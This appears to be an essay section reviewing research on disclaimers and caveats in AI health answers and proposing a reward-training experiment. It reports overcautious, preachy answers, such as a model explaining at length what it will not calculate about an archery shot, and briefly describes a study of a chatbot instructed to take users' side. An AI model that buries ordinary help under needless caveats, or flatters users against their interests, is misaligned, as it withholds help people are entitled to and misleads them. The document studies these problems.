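The five-point scale ranks "see a doctor if it gets worse" below "see a doctor", although the conditional advice is better for a mild complaint. Anyone reusing the scale should fix this. The grade also reflects only the strongest referral in an answer, and Reis and colleagues did not assess where it appeared. Position could matter a great deal because Grok 3's answers averaged 785 words and Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 215, so Grok's readers would reach a referral in the last sentence much later, if at all.

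### Why the audits cannot identify a cause

None of these results shows that fine-grained feedback removed disclaimers or preserved referrals. Developers change the training data, the reward and the model's instructions between releases, and seldom publish enough detail to separate their effects. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot tell which design changes caused the decline in disclaimers. They found that models that interpreted medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but accuracy and disclaimer rates could both have changed as models got newer.

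Holistic feedback could produce the same decline, since people in the PRISM dataset gave lower ratings to answers with more refusal or disclaimer wording. A developer could also have asked for fewer disclaimers. To attribute a change to sentence-level rewards, researchers would need two models that differ only in the reward.

### What disclaimers do to readers

Sharma and colleagues recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Whether that would protect anyone depends on how readers respond to it, and experiments give only modest reason for optimism.

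In the most favourable study, *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw the advice with the model's less certain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw advice that implied the answer without stating it.

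The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice conflicted with their first answer.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 66% | 71% | 52% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% |
| Rate of following correct advice ÷ rate of following wrong advice | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 |

A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice equally often. The disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). Highlighting helped people resist wrong advice but seemed to make them ignore good advice too, and its effect on the ratio was not significant.

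The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the bean-counting questions. With so many comparisons, one result at p = 0.04 is weak evidence. The disclaimer also had an advantage over "I am an AI, not a doctor" because it told readers to do something.

A larger experiment found that simply telling users a chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. One version said only that the chatbot was AI, a second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

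The two stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. No banner significantly changed how far people thought they were in the right (reductions of 0.05 to 0.09) or how willing they were to repair the relationship (changes of −0.01 to +0.06). Readers can trust a source less and still take its advice, so an audit that measures only trust may overstate how much a caveat protects them.

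These results don't prove that the banners had no effect on behaviour. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and only two of the six results were precise enough to clearly rule out a larger one. A banner about flattery is also very different from a drug warning, which gives the reader a specific fact.

Reis and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results, including one in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional. They suggest that the type of disclaimer may explain the disagreement. That is consistent with the other evidence, which is limited. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a hedge attached to an answer led people to look it up about 90% of the time, a much stronger response than any banner produced. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but a caveat about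 a particular claim at least gives the reader something to check.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging reduced people's confidence and their acceptance of AI answers without making their decisions more accurate. Showing uncertainty in finer detail can also have unwanted effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on displays of uncertainty, marking individual tokens increased people's agreement with the AI. Marking uncertain relations left agreement unchanged but led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, perhaps because the display gave them the impression that the answer had already been checked. A developer should therefore test hedges on both correct and incorrect answers, and record whether readers check anything.

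### Repeated exposure

These experiments barely test the fear that boilerplate teaches readers to skip warnings, because that fear is about what happens after many disclaimers. Participants in the bean-counting study saw at most four, and half of the participants finished within ten minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that the disclaimers' effect would last, citing alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. The banner experiment covered a single conversation.

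*The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers in high-stakes advice, also leaves repeated exposure to future work. It found disclaimers ineffective, but it had only 52 respondents and did not check whether they had read the disclaimers. Repeated exposure is also hard to study because, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), recent reviews find no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated interactions.

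A simple experiment could isolate the effect of repeated disclaimers. Two groups would read the same 20 health answers over two weeks, but one group would see "I am an AI, not a doctor" at the end of every answer. The last answer would contain the ulcer warning, and every participant would have a card saying that they take warfarin. If fewer people in the disclaimer group asked a pharmacist before taking the tablets, the disclaimers would have done harm that a reviewer couldn't detect from any single answer.

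### What developers say they want

In their documents, developers ask for fewer needless caveats and continued honesty about doubt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty, and giving users what they need for an informed decision, among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. In the February 2025 version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Express uncertainty" is a guideline that context can override, while "Provide information without giving regulated advice" has developer-level authority, so users cannot override it.

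Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and treats excessive caution as a risk as real as harm. It asks the model to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and describes moralising as disrespectful. The ulcer warning fits this guidance because it gives users a fact they can act on, but a lecture rarely would.

OpenAI's March 2026 release note, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, says that users had found the previous model overly cautious or preachy, and that the new one would answer directly "without unnecessary caveats". In its example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The old model first explains at length what it will not calculate, while the new one asks about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and starts on the physics.

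Dropping the old answer's preamble didn't hurt the reader, since the preamble protected nobody near the target. But both answers leave out the warning that a real long-distance shot calls for, which is to make sure the ground beyond the target is clear. The new answer is an improvement if we only count caveats, but neither is selective about which caveats it includes.

The release note gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors but no figure for caveats, necessary or unnecessary. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) repeats the aim of reducing unnecessary caveats and says that the approach to safety is largely unchanged. VentureBeat reported that the card showed regressions on sexual content and self-harm, but did not link them to the change in caveats. A test for disallowed content also would not reveal a missing drug warning.

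OpenAI tests whether its models follow the *Model Spec* as a whole. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts covering 225 rules or parts of rules. GPT-5.3 Instant complied in 84% of cases, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant. With fewer than three prompts per rule on average, the test can reveal when a model ignores a rule completely, but it cannot measure how often the model gives warnings to the people who need them. Guo and Wolfe say the test gives a low-resolution view, and they plan to add more prompts.

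### The missing experiment

Experiments on fine-grained feedback have measured length, accuracy and preference, while audits of caveats have studied models whose training is mostly secret. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare their caveats.

Three kinds of reward are worth comparing: holistic, sentence-level (judging each sentence on its own) and deletion-based. With deletion-based rewards, the model's training on each sentence should use only that sentence's credit, because adding the credits together rewards warnings too much.

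The same judge should supply all the scores, using one of two sets of instructions. Under the first, it scores only how well the text answers the question. Under the second, it also counts harm prevented, using information about which hazards apply to which users. Training a model on each combination of the three rewards and two sets of instructions gives six versions. Without the second set, we couldn't tell whether the model lost warnings because the reward was divided or because the judge gave them no credit.

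The versions being compared also need to have drifted equally far from the starting model, which Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment didn't control for. Each version needs several training runs, and the test should include hazards that never came up in training. It takes about 290 at-risk conversations per version to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of at-risk users who get a warning, or more if many of the conversations concern the same hazard.

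The form of the rewards suggests what to expect:

| Reward | Judge considers only the question | Judge also counts harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Slow loss of warnings; disclaimers may survive in good answers | Slow gain in useful warnings |
| Sentence-level | Fast loss of separate warnings, some of which move into other sentences | More warnings, including repeated ones |
| Deletion-based | Fast loss of warnings | More warnings for users at risk, and fewer disclaimers |

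Comparing the three rewards within each column would test these predictions. If the rewards produced similar caveats under the same instructions, developers could stop worrying about sentence scoring itself and focus on what the judge counts as valuable.

In the reader test, each participant would get a card with a short medical history, read one model's answer and decide whether to take the drug, ask a pharmacist first or avoid it. About 360 readers per version would be enough to detect a rise from 60% to 70% in correct decisions. Half the readers should get a history that makes the drug risky. The effect may differ between the two halves, and a developer who wants a separate result for each would need about 720 readers per version.

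The first three measures would be much cheaper, because a language model can label the answers once people have checked a sample of its labels. A group with a small budget could train a small open-weight model, apply those three measures every 50 training steps, and run the reader test only on the two versions that differ most.
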